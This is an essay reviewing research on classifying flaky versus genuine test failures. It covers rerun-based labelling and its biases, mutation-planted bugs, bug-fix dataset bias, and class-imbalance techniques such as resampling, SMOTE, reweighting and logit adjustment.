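*230,439 Test Failures Later* gives a better idea of what logs can add, because it uses only tests with both flaky and genuine failures. The researchers took 498 flaky tests from 22 open-source Java projects and planted small bugs to produce genuine failures. They then labelled a failure as flaky if its stack trace matched an earlier flaky failure and no genuine one. In WildFly, this method correctly labelled 38 of the 50 flaky failures and mislabelled none of the 4,364 genuine ones. In Apache HttpCore, it recognised none of the 354 flaky failures, and 2,096 of the 8,021 genuine ones matched a flaky failure. Matching worked best when error messages were specific. It often failed when a test reported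 only that a result was wrong, because flaky and genuine failures can both produce that report.

A method that compared the words in the logs did much better, recognising about 99% of the flaky failures while dismissing about 1% of the genuine ones. It would probably do worse on new failures. Almost every flaky failure in the data exactly matched another from the same test, so the training data usually contained near-copies of the failures used for evaluation. Artificial bugs may also leave clearer traces than real ones.

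The closest industrial comparison is from SAP. Hong and Yoo (2023), in *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*, compared new error messages with those from past flaky failures of the HANA database. Precision was at least 96%, and the method saved about 62% of the machine time that reruns would have used. These figures are encouraging, but precision for the flaky class doesn't measure what share of genuine failures the method would dismiss, and in Chromium, always answering "flaky" would give a precision above 96%.

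A lower precision can be more impressive where flaky failures are less common. *When Life Gives You Oranges*, by Lampel, Just and colleagues, describes a model that used run times and processor load to classify failed jobs at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Staff had labelled the jobs by hand. Average precision was 73% and recall was 82%. On average, 67% of the failures were flaky, so always answering "flaky" would have a precision of roughly 67%. The model's gain of about six points is small, but it's much larger than the 0.3 points the test-trained model gained in Chromium.

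At the database company PingCAP, flaky failures are the rare class. In *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a main benchmark of 3,680 failed runs, of which 462 (12.6%) are flaky. Their system uses measurements from the two minutes before each failure, such as disk delays and how long operations wait for one another. Unlike a test's code, these measurements can change from one failure to the next. The paper also uses a real trace from the company's TiDB database, but it describes its benchmarks as synthetic, so its main results are weaker evidence about real failures than Chromium's.

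Research on predicting flaky tests has continued, with mixed results. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) applied the word-counting method to SAP's tests and reports a 92% F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. This is evidence that the method can find flaky tests in a large company's code, but it doesn't show that a team can safely ignore those tests when they fail.

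Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, doubt that code alone is enough even to identify flaky tests. They trained two detectors based on a language model for code and evaluated them on projects not in the training data. On a collection of 54,468 tests, 1,319 of them flaky, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.035 and 0.070 for the flaky class, while calling every test flaky would score 0.054. They did far better on a smaller benchmark, probably because most of its flaky tests were of kinds that are easy to recognise from code.

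Like Haben and colleagues, they recommend predicting whether a particular failure is flaky. But when they examined 86 flaky tests of whole applications, the test code and log together weren't enough to identify a cause for 58% of them.

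## How labels are collected and what that does to the class rates

Of the 54,468 tests that Gültekin and colleagues used, 2.4% were flaky. They started from an older benchmark in which 84% were flaky. They kept only developer-confirmed flaky tests from the 57 projects they could build, and used repeated runs to check that other tests weren't flaky. Both percentages depend mainly on which tests the researchers included and how they labelled them, so a team can't use either to estimate how common flaky tests are in its own code.

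Base rates for failures have the same weakness. Someone has to classify each past failure, and their method affects how many end up in each class.

### Rerun budgets

Many datasets of flaky failures use rerun labels. A failure counts as flaky if at least one rerun passes within the budget (the number of reruns allowed) and as persistent otherwise. If each rerun has the same chance p of passing and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass in n reruns is

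$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Chromium's servers allow five reruns of a failed test. If a flaky failure passes half the time, five reruns will expose it 97% of the time. If it passes one time in five, they will expose it only 67% of the time, and the records will list the other third of such failures as persistent. An extra rerun can change a label from persistent to flaky but never the reverse, so a low limit on reruns undercounts flaky failures.

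In the running example, suppose 8,000 of the 9,000 flaky failures pass 90% of their reruns. The other 1,000, perhaps caused by overloaded machines, pass only 20%. The 1,000 failures with other causes never pass a rerun.

| Reruns allowed | Labelled flaky | Labelled persistent | Share of persistent labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7,400 | 2,600 | 62% |
| 3 | 8,480 | 1,520 | 34% |
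| 5 | 8,672 | 1,328 | 25% |
| 10 | 8,893 | 1,107 | 10% |

Cutting the budget from ten reruns to three barely changes the flaky rate, which falls from 89% to 85%. But the share of wrong labels in the persistent class rises from 10% to 34%, because the class is so small that a few hundred errors make up much of it. Product defects should make up one in ten persistent failures, but with three reruns they make up about one in fifteen.

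The same formula applies when researchers search for flaky tests by running them repeatedly, with p as the chance that a run fails. Gültekin and colleagues ran tests 500 times, which gives a 99.3% chance of catching a test that fails 1% of the time. But in the data behind *230,439 Test Failures Later*, 90 flaky tests failed just once in 10,000 runs. If their true failure rate is one in 10,000, a search with 500 runs would have only about a 5% chance of catching each one.

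Rerun budgets are small mainly because reruns take time. Haben and colleagues' 2021 study of Chromium found that classifying about 1.2 million failures took 686 hours of reruns, or about 20 minutes per build. But more reruns find more flakiness. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a tool that reran failed jobs up to ten times if developers' own reruns hadn't produced a pass. It found 83 more flaky jobs, and a later analysis found 4 more that the tool had missed.

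The formula is probably too optimistic, because reruns often aren't independent. If a machine is overloaded, an immediate rerun on it is likely to fail for the same reason. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), which ran each test 10,000 times per release, warns that the number of reruns the formula gives may therefore be too low. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites an earlier study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures.

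### SCOUT's correction

Part of SCOUT, the triage system from Zhu and colleagues, corrects for reruns that were never done. It replaces each yes-or-no label with the probability that a larger rerun budget would have produced a pass. That probability is 1 if any of the actual reruns passed, and SCOUT estimates it if they all failed.

It starts from a prior, a description of how pass rates vary before anyone has rerun this particular failure. The prior is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, which work like a tally of α passes and β failures from earlier experience. The expected pass rate is α/(α + β). After R failed reruns, Bayes' rule simply adds R to the tally of failures, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + R. The soft label for a larger budget R′ is then

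$$1 - \prod_{k=R+1}^{R'} \frac{\beta+k-1}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}$$

Each fraction in the product is the chance that rerun number k fails, given that all the earlier ones did.

Suppose α and β are both 1, which makes every pass rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After two failed reruns the tally is one pass and three failures, so the third rerun has a 3/4 chance of failing. If it fails, the fourth has a 4/5 chance of failing, and if that fails too, the fifth has a 5/6 chance. The chance that all three fail is 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 0.5. The soft label for a budget of five is therefore 0.5 instead of the ordinary label of 0, so the failure counts in training as half flaky and half persistent.

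The soft label depends heavily on the prior. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues estimated the prior's parameters from the training data as α = 0.79 and β = 42.20, which implies an average pass rate of 1.8%. With that prior and a budget of eight reruns, a test that has failed its first three reruns gets a soft label of 0.08. With a prior that treats every pass rate as equally likely, it would get 0.56.

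The fitted prior implies that 5.3% of failures would pass within three reruns and 12.8% within eight, so raising the budget from three reruns to eight would more than double the flaky rate on the same failures. Giving a soft label of 0.08 to each of the 94.7% that would not pass within three reruns raises the three-rerun rate to 12.8%. This correction doesn't identify which of those failures are flaky, since they all get the same label. A model that learned the new labels perfectly would give higher scores than before but rank the failures in the same order.

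Zhu and colleagues tested the correction by training models on only three of the eight reruns for each failure and comparing their predictions with labels from all eight. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.320 with ordinary three-rerun labels and 0.027 with soft labels. The benchmark is simulated, so a program generated both the failures and their chances of passing a rerun.

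The improvement probably has little to do with missing reruns. Labels that undercount flakiness should make a model's flaky scores too low, but the uncorrected model scored 99% of failures above about 13%, when only 12.55% of failures were flaky. A similar model trained on the full eight-rerun labels had a slightly worse calibration error of 0.345. Scores that are too high for nearly every failure look more like the effect of training on balanced classes. The improvement was much smaller on 341 failures provoked in a real TiDB database, where the error fell from 0.195 to 0.157 (with three reruns checked against five).

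SCOUT's soft labels also predict only what more reruns would show. If an overloaded machine would make a test fail all eight reruns, the reference label based on those reruns also counts the failure as persistent, so correcting other labels to match it can't fix the error.

### Failures that nobody reran

Often there are no reruns to correct. Zhu and colleagues also collected the histories of 36 open-source projects from GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically, and found 36,241 episodes in which a run failed. They found no later run of the same code within 24 hours for 32,288 of these episodes (89%). The flaky rate would be at most 11% if those failures were all persistent, and at least 89% if they were all flaky. With this data alone, narrowing that range requires assumptions about the missing reruns.

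The 3,953 episodes with a rerun don't represent the rest well, because developers are more likely to rerun a failure that already looks flaky. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem by allowing reruns only for some kinds of error. Soft labels still worked well in the simulation, and giving extra weight to the kinds of failure that rarely got a rerun didn't improve them. But we can't learn from a simulation how real developers choose which failures to rerun.

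Another approach is to treat missing labels as missing. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, Alencar da Costa and colleagues (2026) studied 77,354 build failures in seven Apache projects. To find failures unrelated to the developer's latest change, they searched developers' comments for phrases such as "unrelated" and "not relevant", and found 10,316 probable cases. Counting the rest as related would have implied that the latest change caused 87% of failures, but developers may just not have commented on many of them. The researchers therefore treated the rest as unlabelled.

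One standard method for such data estimates what fraction of the true cases have a label and divides the model's scores by that fraction. It assumes the labelled cases are a random sample of the true ones. Rerun labels break this assumption, because a flaky failure that often passes when rerun is much more likely to be labelled flaky than one that rarely passes. When Zhu and colleagues tried this method on their labels from three reruns, calibration error rose from 0.320 to 0.598.

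### The feedback loop

Once a team starts using a triage model, the model influences the labels used to train the next one. SCOUT is partly protected against this because the system reruns the job when SCOUT predicts that a failure is flaky, and the rerun can contradict the prediction.

Triage models are appealing largely because they can replace reruns. Haben and colleagues' 2021 classifier took 2.2 seconds to sort failures that needed 686 hours of reruns. But a team that skips the reruns also loses the evidence that would have exposed the model's mistakes. If the team then records every dismissed failure as flaky, the failures that the model wrongly dismissed enter the training data with the wrong label.

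The classifier in the running example flags 80 of the 100 defects and dismisses the other 20, so the records will contain 80 defects and 9,920 other failures. The apparent base rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. Testing the next model on these records won't reveal the problem, because a model that flags the same failures as the first will catch all 80 recorded defects and appear to have 100% recall.

The loss can also grow. Suppose 30 of the 100 defects produce a timeout message that also appears in 90 other failures, and the team flags any failure with a score above 20%. Defects make up 25% of the failures with this message, which is enough for a flag. Suppose the first model then dismisses 10 of the 30 because they came from a test suite with a reputation for flakiness. The records now contain 20 defects in 120 timeouts, or 17%. If the second model relies on the message alone, it will dismiss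 all 120. If the next 10,000 failures resemble the first, their records will contain only 60 defects, none with the timeout message.

This decline doesn't always happen. If the second model flags the same kinds of failure as the first, the records will still contain about 80 defects per 10,000 failures, and about 20 will stay hidden each time. Users may eventually report some of the hidden defects, but somebody would have to trace each report to the original test failure to correct the label.

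A more dependable remedy is to investigate a random sample of dismissed failures, whatever their scores. The team knows each failure's chance of being sampled, so it can weight the results as survey statisticians do. But the sample needs to be fairly large. If the team sampled one in twenty of the 9,700 dismissed failures, it would investigate 485 and find, on average, one of the 20 missed defects. About 36% of the time it would find none.

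### Making genuine failures by mutation

Some teams have too few recorded defects to train on, however they handle labels. They can create more by planting bugs, as *230,439 Test Failures Later* did. Its team knew of no accessible collection that had both flaky and genuine failures from the same tests. Running unchanged code thousands of times gives only flaky failures, while people who collect real bugs usually leave out flaky tests to make the bugs easier to study.

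The researchers therefore used mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. When a test failed on a mutant, the tool reran it 20 times, and the researchers kept the failure only if the test failed every time. These tests had failed in about 1.6% of runs on unaltered code, on average, so a chance failure would almost never repeat 20 times. The check is weaker for very unreliable tests, since a test that fails nine times in ten would fail all 20 reruns about 12% of the time.

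In Chromium, 22,477 tests had only flaky failures, 1,446 had only genuine ones and 897 had both. A classifier trained on data like that could score well by memorising test names, which often appear in error logs, so the researchers kept only tests with both kinds of failure. The name of such a test doesn't determine the kind of failure, though it is still a clue when most of the test's failures are of one kind. This requirement left a smaller and less typical set of tests. The mutation tool didn't work on all the code, so only 498 of 811 flaky tests remained, including 12 of 163 from the Spring Boot project.

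The finished dataset has 149,909 genuine failures and 80,530 flaky ones, so 35% are flaky. That rate depends on how many mutants the tool made and how many times the researchers ran the tests, so a team shouldn't mistake it for a base rate. Counting identical failures only once leaves 52,014 genuine failures and 763 flaky ones, which lowers the flaky share to 1.4%.

Results for the method that compared stack traces varied enormously between projects:

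| Project | Flaky failures recognised | Genuine failures dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache Ambari | 4,003 of 4,063 (98.5%) | 5 of 11,045 (0.05%) |
| OkHttp | 16,517 of 26,486 (62%) | 107 of 33,949 (0.3%) |
| Alluxio | 9,173 of 16,858 (54%) | 1,933 of 32,795 (6%) |
| Java-WebSocket | 596 of 2,143 (28%) | 531 of 1,116 (48%) |
| Undertow | 8 of 92 (9%) | 943 of 2,306 (41%) |

The ratio of flaky to genuine failures didn't explain these differences. In Ambari, 47 of the 51 flaky tests always failed together with the same messages, so the excellent result may depend on a single underlying fault. In Alluxio, 90% of the flaky failures that the method didn't recognise were null-pointer errors. These occur when a program tries to use an object that isn't there, which can have almost any cause.

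It isn't clear how closely planted defects, or mutants, resemble real ones. The paper cites research that supports using mutants as substitutes for real faults, but that work mainly tests whether tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs. Training a triage model on mutants has a stricter requirement, which is that their failure logs look like those of real bugs. Null-pointer errors account for 42,264 of the planted failures, or 28%. Some mutations cause these errors directly by making a function return null, while a developer's mistake may be more likely to produce a plausible wrong answer. A classifier trained on mutants could learn to recognise patterns specific to the mutation tool.

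All the failures also came from a single version of each project's code. The most accurate method in the study, which compared the words in the logs, could use line numbers to tell failures apart, but in a real project those numbers shift whenever somebody edits the file.

### The dispute over bug-fix datasets

Defect prediction uses a program's history to guess which parts of the code contain bugs, and research on it has produced the longest argument about whether skewed labels matter. The labels usually come from developers' notes on their changes. If a note mentions a bug report, researchers assume that the changed code contained that bug, but developers often leave the mention out. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) could link only 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs to changes in the Apache web server, and 2,754 of 33,924 in OpenOffice.

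Links were missing more often for some kinds of bugs than for others. In Apache, 63% of minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of "blocker" bugs, the most severe kind. If a project had 20 blockers and 80 minor bugs, a dataset of only the linked bugs would, at those rates, contain about 3 blockers and 50 minor bugs, so the blockers' share would fall from 20% to 6%. Bugs that experienced developers had handled were also over-represented in most of the projects.

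Bird and colleagues then trained BugCache, a system that keeps a running list of likely bug locations, on deliberately skewed samples. When they used only minor or only critical bugs, it got better at predicting bugs of that severity. A milder skew had a smaller effect. But they had only linked bugs to test on, so they couldn't measure how well BugCache would predict unlinked ones.

In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, Nguyen, Adams and Hassan replied with data from IBM's Jazz project, where the tools required developers to link each change to a report. Even there, 15% of fixed defects had no link. The severity bias was absent from this data, but experienced developers were still over-represented. They concluded that some of the bias comes from how developers work and would persist even with perfect records. When they read 50 unlinked reports, about half described problems that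 another change seemed to have fixed.

They also argued that prediction models can tolerate a related error, in which a dataset counts feature requests and other tasks as bugs. They counted the bugs in each package of code with and without this error, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.94 or 0.97, depending on the measure. For smaller units of code, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.92. These figures offer limited reassurance, because 73% of the linked reports were real defects, so the larger count consisted mostly of the smaller one and the two were bound to be similar. The comparison also doesn't address Bird and colleagues' main worry, that the most serious bugs were missing.

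Later work is divided. *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), a blog post with preliminary results, reports that this bias has a negligible effect on models that give only a yes-or-no prediction. Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabelled reports didn't affect the precision of defect prediction models, but precision doesn't measure how many defects a model misses. By contrast, Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) call inaccurate labels a severe threat to the field's results. They found that one common way of assigning bugs to releases wrongly labels one file as defective for each file it correctly labels as defective.

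The evidence that models are little affected is therefore mostly about total counts and precision, which can look fine even when a model detects one kind of defect poorly. Labels based on reruns create this risk for triage. A timing bug in the product may make a test fail once and pass on the next run, so the failure will be labeled "flaky" even though users will run into the bug too. Allowing more reruns makes this mistake more likely, and a model trained on such labels will learn to classify timing bugs as flaky.

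## Choosing how much of each class to train on

Once a team has labelled its past failures, it has to decide how many of each class to train on. Using all of them keeps the natural mix, and taking the same number from each class gives a balanced one. Tempered mixes lie in between. They make each class's share proportional to its count raised to a power a, so that class k, with n_k examples, gets the share

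$$s_k = \frac{n_k^{a}}{\sum_j n_j^{a}}$$

Setting a to 1 gives the natural mix, and setting it to 0 gives equal shares. At 0.5 the rule uses the square roots of the counts. For the four classes in the running example, these are 94.9, 26.5, 14.1 and 10, which add up to 145.5. Flaky failures therefore get 94.9/145.5, or 65%, of the mix.

| Cause | Failures | Natural (a = 1) | Tempered (a = 0.5) | Equal (a = 0) |
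| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaky | 9,000 | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| Infrastructure fault | 700 | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Faulty test | 200 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Product defect | 100 | 1% | 7% | 25% |

Flaky failures outnumber defects by 90 to 1 in the natural mix and by 9.5 to 1 in the tempered one. Engineers who train language models use the same rule to divide training text among languages. But the rule doesn't determine the right value of a, and in some conditions the choice makes no difference.

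### What a new mix does to the scores

With two classes and exact probabilities, changing the class mix shifts every failure's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking or the AUC, as Guéneau and colleagues proved. The proof covers any method that adds defects drawn evenly from the whole class, because this leaves the distribution of defects within the class unchanged.

With more than two classes, the tempered mix can change how failures rank. Suppose failure A has a 10% chance of being a defect and a 90% chance of being flaky, while failure B has a 20% chance of being a defect and an 80% chance of being a faulty test. The tempered mix multiplies the odds of "defect" against "flaky" by about 9.5, but the odds of "defect" against "faulty test" by only 1.4. This raises A's score for "defect" to 51% and B's to 26%, so a developer who reads the highest-scoring failures first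 would read A before B, although B is twice as likely to be a defect. Converting the scores back to the real rates restores the right order.

All this assumes exact probabilities. Real models estimate probabilities from limited data, and a different mix of classes may provide more examples of the class that is hardest to learn.

### When the number of examples is fixed

When the number of training examples is fixed, each extra defect takes the place of some other failure. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, measured this trade-off on 26 data sets, in which the rare class made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of cases. They set aside a quarter of each data set for testing, at its natural rates. They built training sets of one fixed size from the rest, using 13 mixes that ranged from 2% to 95% rare cases and included the natural mix. They trained a decision tree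 on each and repeated this 30 times. Before scoring a tree, they adjusted its probabilities to the natural rates, so that a tree trained on a balanced set wouldn't do badly just because the rare class was more common in its training data.

The best mix depended on the measure. Five of the data sets show the range of results:

| Task | Rare class | Error, natural mix | Error, balanced mix | Lowest error (share of rare cases) | AUC, natural mix | AUC, balanced mix |
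| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising the letter A | 3.9% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.6% (10%) | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Recognising a handwritten digit | 9.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% (40%) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Business or home phone line | 18.2% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 12.3% (10%) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Contraceptive choice | 22.6% | 30.5% | 39.7% | 24.1% (2%) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Income, from census records | 23.9% | 17.3% | 20.1% | 16.9% (10%) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

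Measured by error rate, the natural mix was clearly worse than the best mix on 9 of the 26 data sets, and the balanced mix was clearly worse on the 12 most lopsided. Measured by AUC, the balanced mix was among the best on 19 data sets and the natural mix on 14.

The two measures can diverge widely, as they did for the letter A. The tree trained on a balanced mix got 5.4% of the letters wrong, while always answering "not A" would have got only 3.9% wrong. Yet the balanced tree ranked the letters far better than the tree trained on the natural mix. Each training set had about 585 examples, so the natural mix contained only about 23 As and the balanced mix about 292. The result is compatible with the proof by Guéneau and colleagues because the trees were far from exact and the mix determined how many As they learned from.

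Choosing the class mix that gives the lowest error rate can also produce a useless model. On five data sets, the lowest error came from training sets with only 2% rare cases. On four of those five, including the contraceptive data, always predicting the common class would have made fewer mistakes.

The class mix mattered less as the training sets grew. Moving from the natural mix to 80% rare cases raised AUC from 0.68 to 0.73 with about 70 census records, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 with about 8,800.

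Weiss and Provost also tested a way to find a good mix without collecting examples that go unused. It starts with a small part of the budget and tries a wide range of mixes, then repeatedly doubles the training set while narrowing the range around the best mix so far. They compared this with using the natural mix to optimize error rate and the balanced mix to optimize AUC. Over seven data sets and both measures, their method did better in 10 comparisons and equally well in the other 4.

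A triage team can't copy this design directly, because Weiss and Provost assumed that they knew each example's class before acquiring it. In triage, finding out the class is usually what takes the most work. At a 1% base rate, a team would have to investigate about 5,000 random failures to find 50 defects. Investigating only failures that the running example's classifier flags would reduce that to about 190, but the team would find only the kinds of defect that the classifier already catches. Splitting the effort between flagged and random failures is a reasonable compromise.

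### Dropping, copying and inventing examples

Undersampling drops examples of the common classes. To balance the four classes in the running example this way, a team would keep 100 failures of each and discard the other 9,600. The tempered mix would keep about 1,455 failures, 949 of them flaky. Undersampling reduces the variety of flaky failures, and the model needs that variety to avoid false alarms. Weiss and Provost describe a remedy by Chan and Stolfo, who trained several models, each on all the rare cases and a different selection of common ones, and combined their predictions. In the running example, 99 such models, each trained on the same 100 defects and a different 100 of the other failures, would use all the data.

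Oversampling repeats examples of the rare classes. Bringing defects up to 9,000 means using each one 90 times. This discards no data, but it slows training and adds no information. Weiss and Provost warn that a learning algorithm may then form a rule that covers a single repeated example. If one defect's log contains an unusual machine name, the training set will contain 90 copies of that defect, all with that name.

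SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents rare cases by blending real ones. It takes a rare case x, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and creates a new case at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + g\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le g \le 1$$

If two defects made their tests run for 10 and 30 seconds and g is 0.25, the new defect has a plausible run time of 15 seconds. But many features of a log don't blend. If one log contains a null-pointer error and the other doesn't, the new case has 0.25 of a null-pointer error. If one defect is in the login page and the other in the database, the blend may look like neither, or like a flaky failure. SMOTE also can't produce examples of a cause that is missing from the recorded defects. Its output belongs only in the training set.

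The proof that rankings stay unchanged doesn't apply to SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like. Guéneau and colleagues show that local changes of this kind can alter the ranking. In their simulations, one of the best methods picked rare cases near the boundary between the classes and added small random variations to them. It beat SMOTE-like blending. But they used artificial data, in which a small variation on a rare case is likely to be another plausible rare case, and that isn't guaranteed with test logs.

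Collecting more real defects is the only one of these options that adds information about how defects vary. By King and Zeng's formula, going from 100 independent defects to 200 would halve the bias in the estimated log-odds, but duplicating the original 100 would not. Finding real defects takes time, though, and deliberately planted defects may not resemble real ones.

Recent comparisons don't favour any one method. *ART* (2025) proposes a way to adjust resampling during training and compares it with simpler methods on five data sets. The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, averaged over 20 runs.

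| Data set | No change | Copying rare cases | Dropping common cases | SMOTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| Yeast (proteins) | 0.515 | 0.473 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| Red Wine (quality) | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| MNIST-LT (digits) | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.671 | not tested |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.684 | not tested |

Dropping common cases helped on one data set and hurt on four, badly on the digits. None of the three methods raised the score by as much as 0.02 over leaving the data alone, and scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.05 from run to run. Resampling can also do harm that F1 doesn't measure. In experiments with two kinds of tree ensemble, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that calibration gets steadily worse as oversampling increases.

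### Weights instead of copies

Reweighting leaves the training set alone and multiplies the loss on each example by a weight. On average it has the same effect as resampling. Suppose example i has loss ℓ_i and weight w_i, and a team draws examples at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. The expected loss of one draw is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\ell_i$$

which is also the weighted average loss over the original training set. Giving each of the 100 defects a weight of 99 is therefore equivalent to including each of them 99 times, and balances them against the 9,900 other failures.

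The two methods differ in how much the training steps vary. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. A random batch of 100 failures contains no defect about 37% of the time. When a batch does contain one, weighting makes that defect count as much as the other 99 failures together. Each batch from a resampled training set is about half defects, which makes training steadier. But *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that resampling can leave out some examples and use computation on repeats of others. For models that train on all the data at once, such as ordinary logistic regression, weights are simpler and avoid both problems.

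### When the weights stop working

Large neural networks can often fit every example in the training set, and when they do, class weights may have almost no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights made the same predictions about as often as networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting points.

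The cause lies in the shape of the usual loss. Call m the margin, meaning the log-odds that the network gives to the right answer. When m is large, the loss is very close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 99 is thus the same as subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which is a big change when margins are around 2. But once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its parameters, which makes all the margins larger. When they reach 100, subtracting 4.6 makes little difference.

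Theorists have shown that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training of a linear model approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights can't move this boundary. A whole-number weight is equivalent to adding copies of an example, and the copies sit in the same place as the original. Oversampling by repetition also adds copies, so its effect should fade too.

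Undersampling is different because it removes examples, including some near the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton dropped pictures from one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weights meant to compensate did not shift them back. This suggests that dropping common cases may work where weights don't, if enough data remains.

How much this matters in practice depends on how long a team trains. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with the most extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. A team that stops early will therefore still see an effect, and its size will depend on when they stop. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, since it keeps the margins from growing without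 limit, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Bachoc and colleagues advise training for longer so that the rare class can catch up, but longer training also weakens any weights meant to help that class.

Wang and colleagues replied that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. With this tail, a weight of 99 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 99, however large the margin is. For a simple linear model with two clusters of data, they proved that the ordinary loss leaves an error of at least one in eight on balanced test data if the imbalance is severe enough. With their loss and a weight equal to the cube of the imbalance ratio (1,000 for a ratio of 10 to 1), the error approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

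Their experiments were less clear-cut. They trained networks on ten times as many cats as dogs and found that the largest weight that kept training stable was about 32. Weighting worked better with the new loss than with the ordinary one, by up to 9 percentage points of accuracy. But stopping early also improved results with the ordinary loss, and dropping cats until the classes were equal was also competitive. A rival loss beat theirs by 2 points after more careful tuning. These results mainly show that a triage team that sets a class weight also has to check that the weight still affects the finished model's answers.

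The problem is much smaller for models that can't fit all their training data. Many triage data sets contain identical logs with different labels. No model can get both labels right, so the weights still determine which kind of mistake it makes.

### Corrections inside the model

Several methods build a correction for class size into the loss or the last layer of a network. Focal loss, which comes from object detection, reduces the loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently. If p is the probability given to the right answer, the loss is

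$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and γ = 2 is a common setting. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 for each of the 100 defects and 0.99 for each of the 9,900 other failures. Under the ordinary loss, the other failures contribute about 30% of the total. With γ = 2 they contribute about 0.005%, so the model learns almost entirely from the defects.

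But focal loss gives difficult examples more relative weight, and mislabelled failures are difficult too. With five reruns, a quarter of the persistent labels in the running example were wrong, and focal loss would increase their relative influence. In the *ART* experiments, focal loss scored within 0.007 of the unmodified method on all five data sets.

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for class size directly. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. If z_k is the logit for class k and π_k is that class's share of the training set, the simplest version picks the class with the largest

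$$z_k - \tau \log \pi_k$$

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this from Bayes' rule. In a well-trained network, each class's logit includes the log of that class's share of the training data, so subtracting that log leaves only the evidence from the input. With τ = 1, the network predicts as though all the classes were equally common. Smaller values of τ correspond to tempered mixes with a = 1 − τ, so if the network's probabilities are exact, τ = 0.5 gives the same answers as training on the square-root mix. The subtraction also avoids retraining. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) note in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* that a team that builds the target rates into its training mix has to train a new model whenever those rates change.

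The other version puts the correction into the training loss, where y is the right class:

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+\tau\log\pi_k}}$$

With τ = 1, this subtracts 4.6 from the logit for "defect" during training and only 0.1 from the logit for "flaky". The network learns higher logits for defects to compensate, and these remain when the team removes the offset after training. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes both versions and applies the method to species with 5 to 6,472 pictures each.

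Logit adjustment has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, but *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a handful of rare examples can't represent everything the model will meet later. Second, according to Wang and colleagues, the effect of offsets in the loss fades, just as the effect of weights does, if training continues long enough with no limits on the parameters. An offset of 4.5 is, after all, equivalent to a weight of 90.

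Combining corrections can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) trained networks on 100 classes of pictures, the largest with 100 times as many examples as the smallest. It added balanced sampling, logit adjustment or both to its own augmentation method.

| Correction | Accuracy, all classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
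| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
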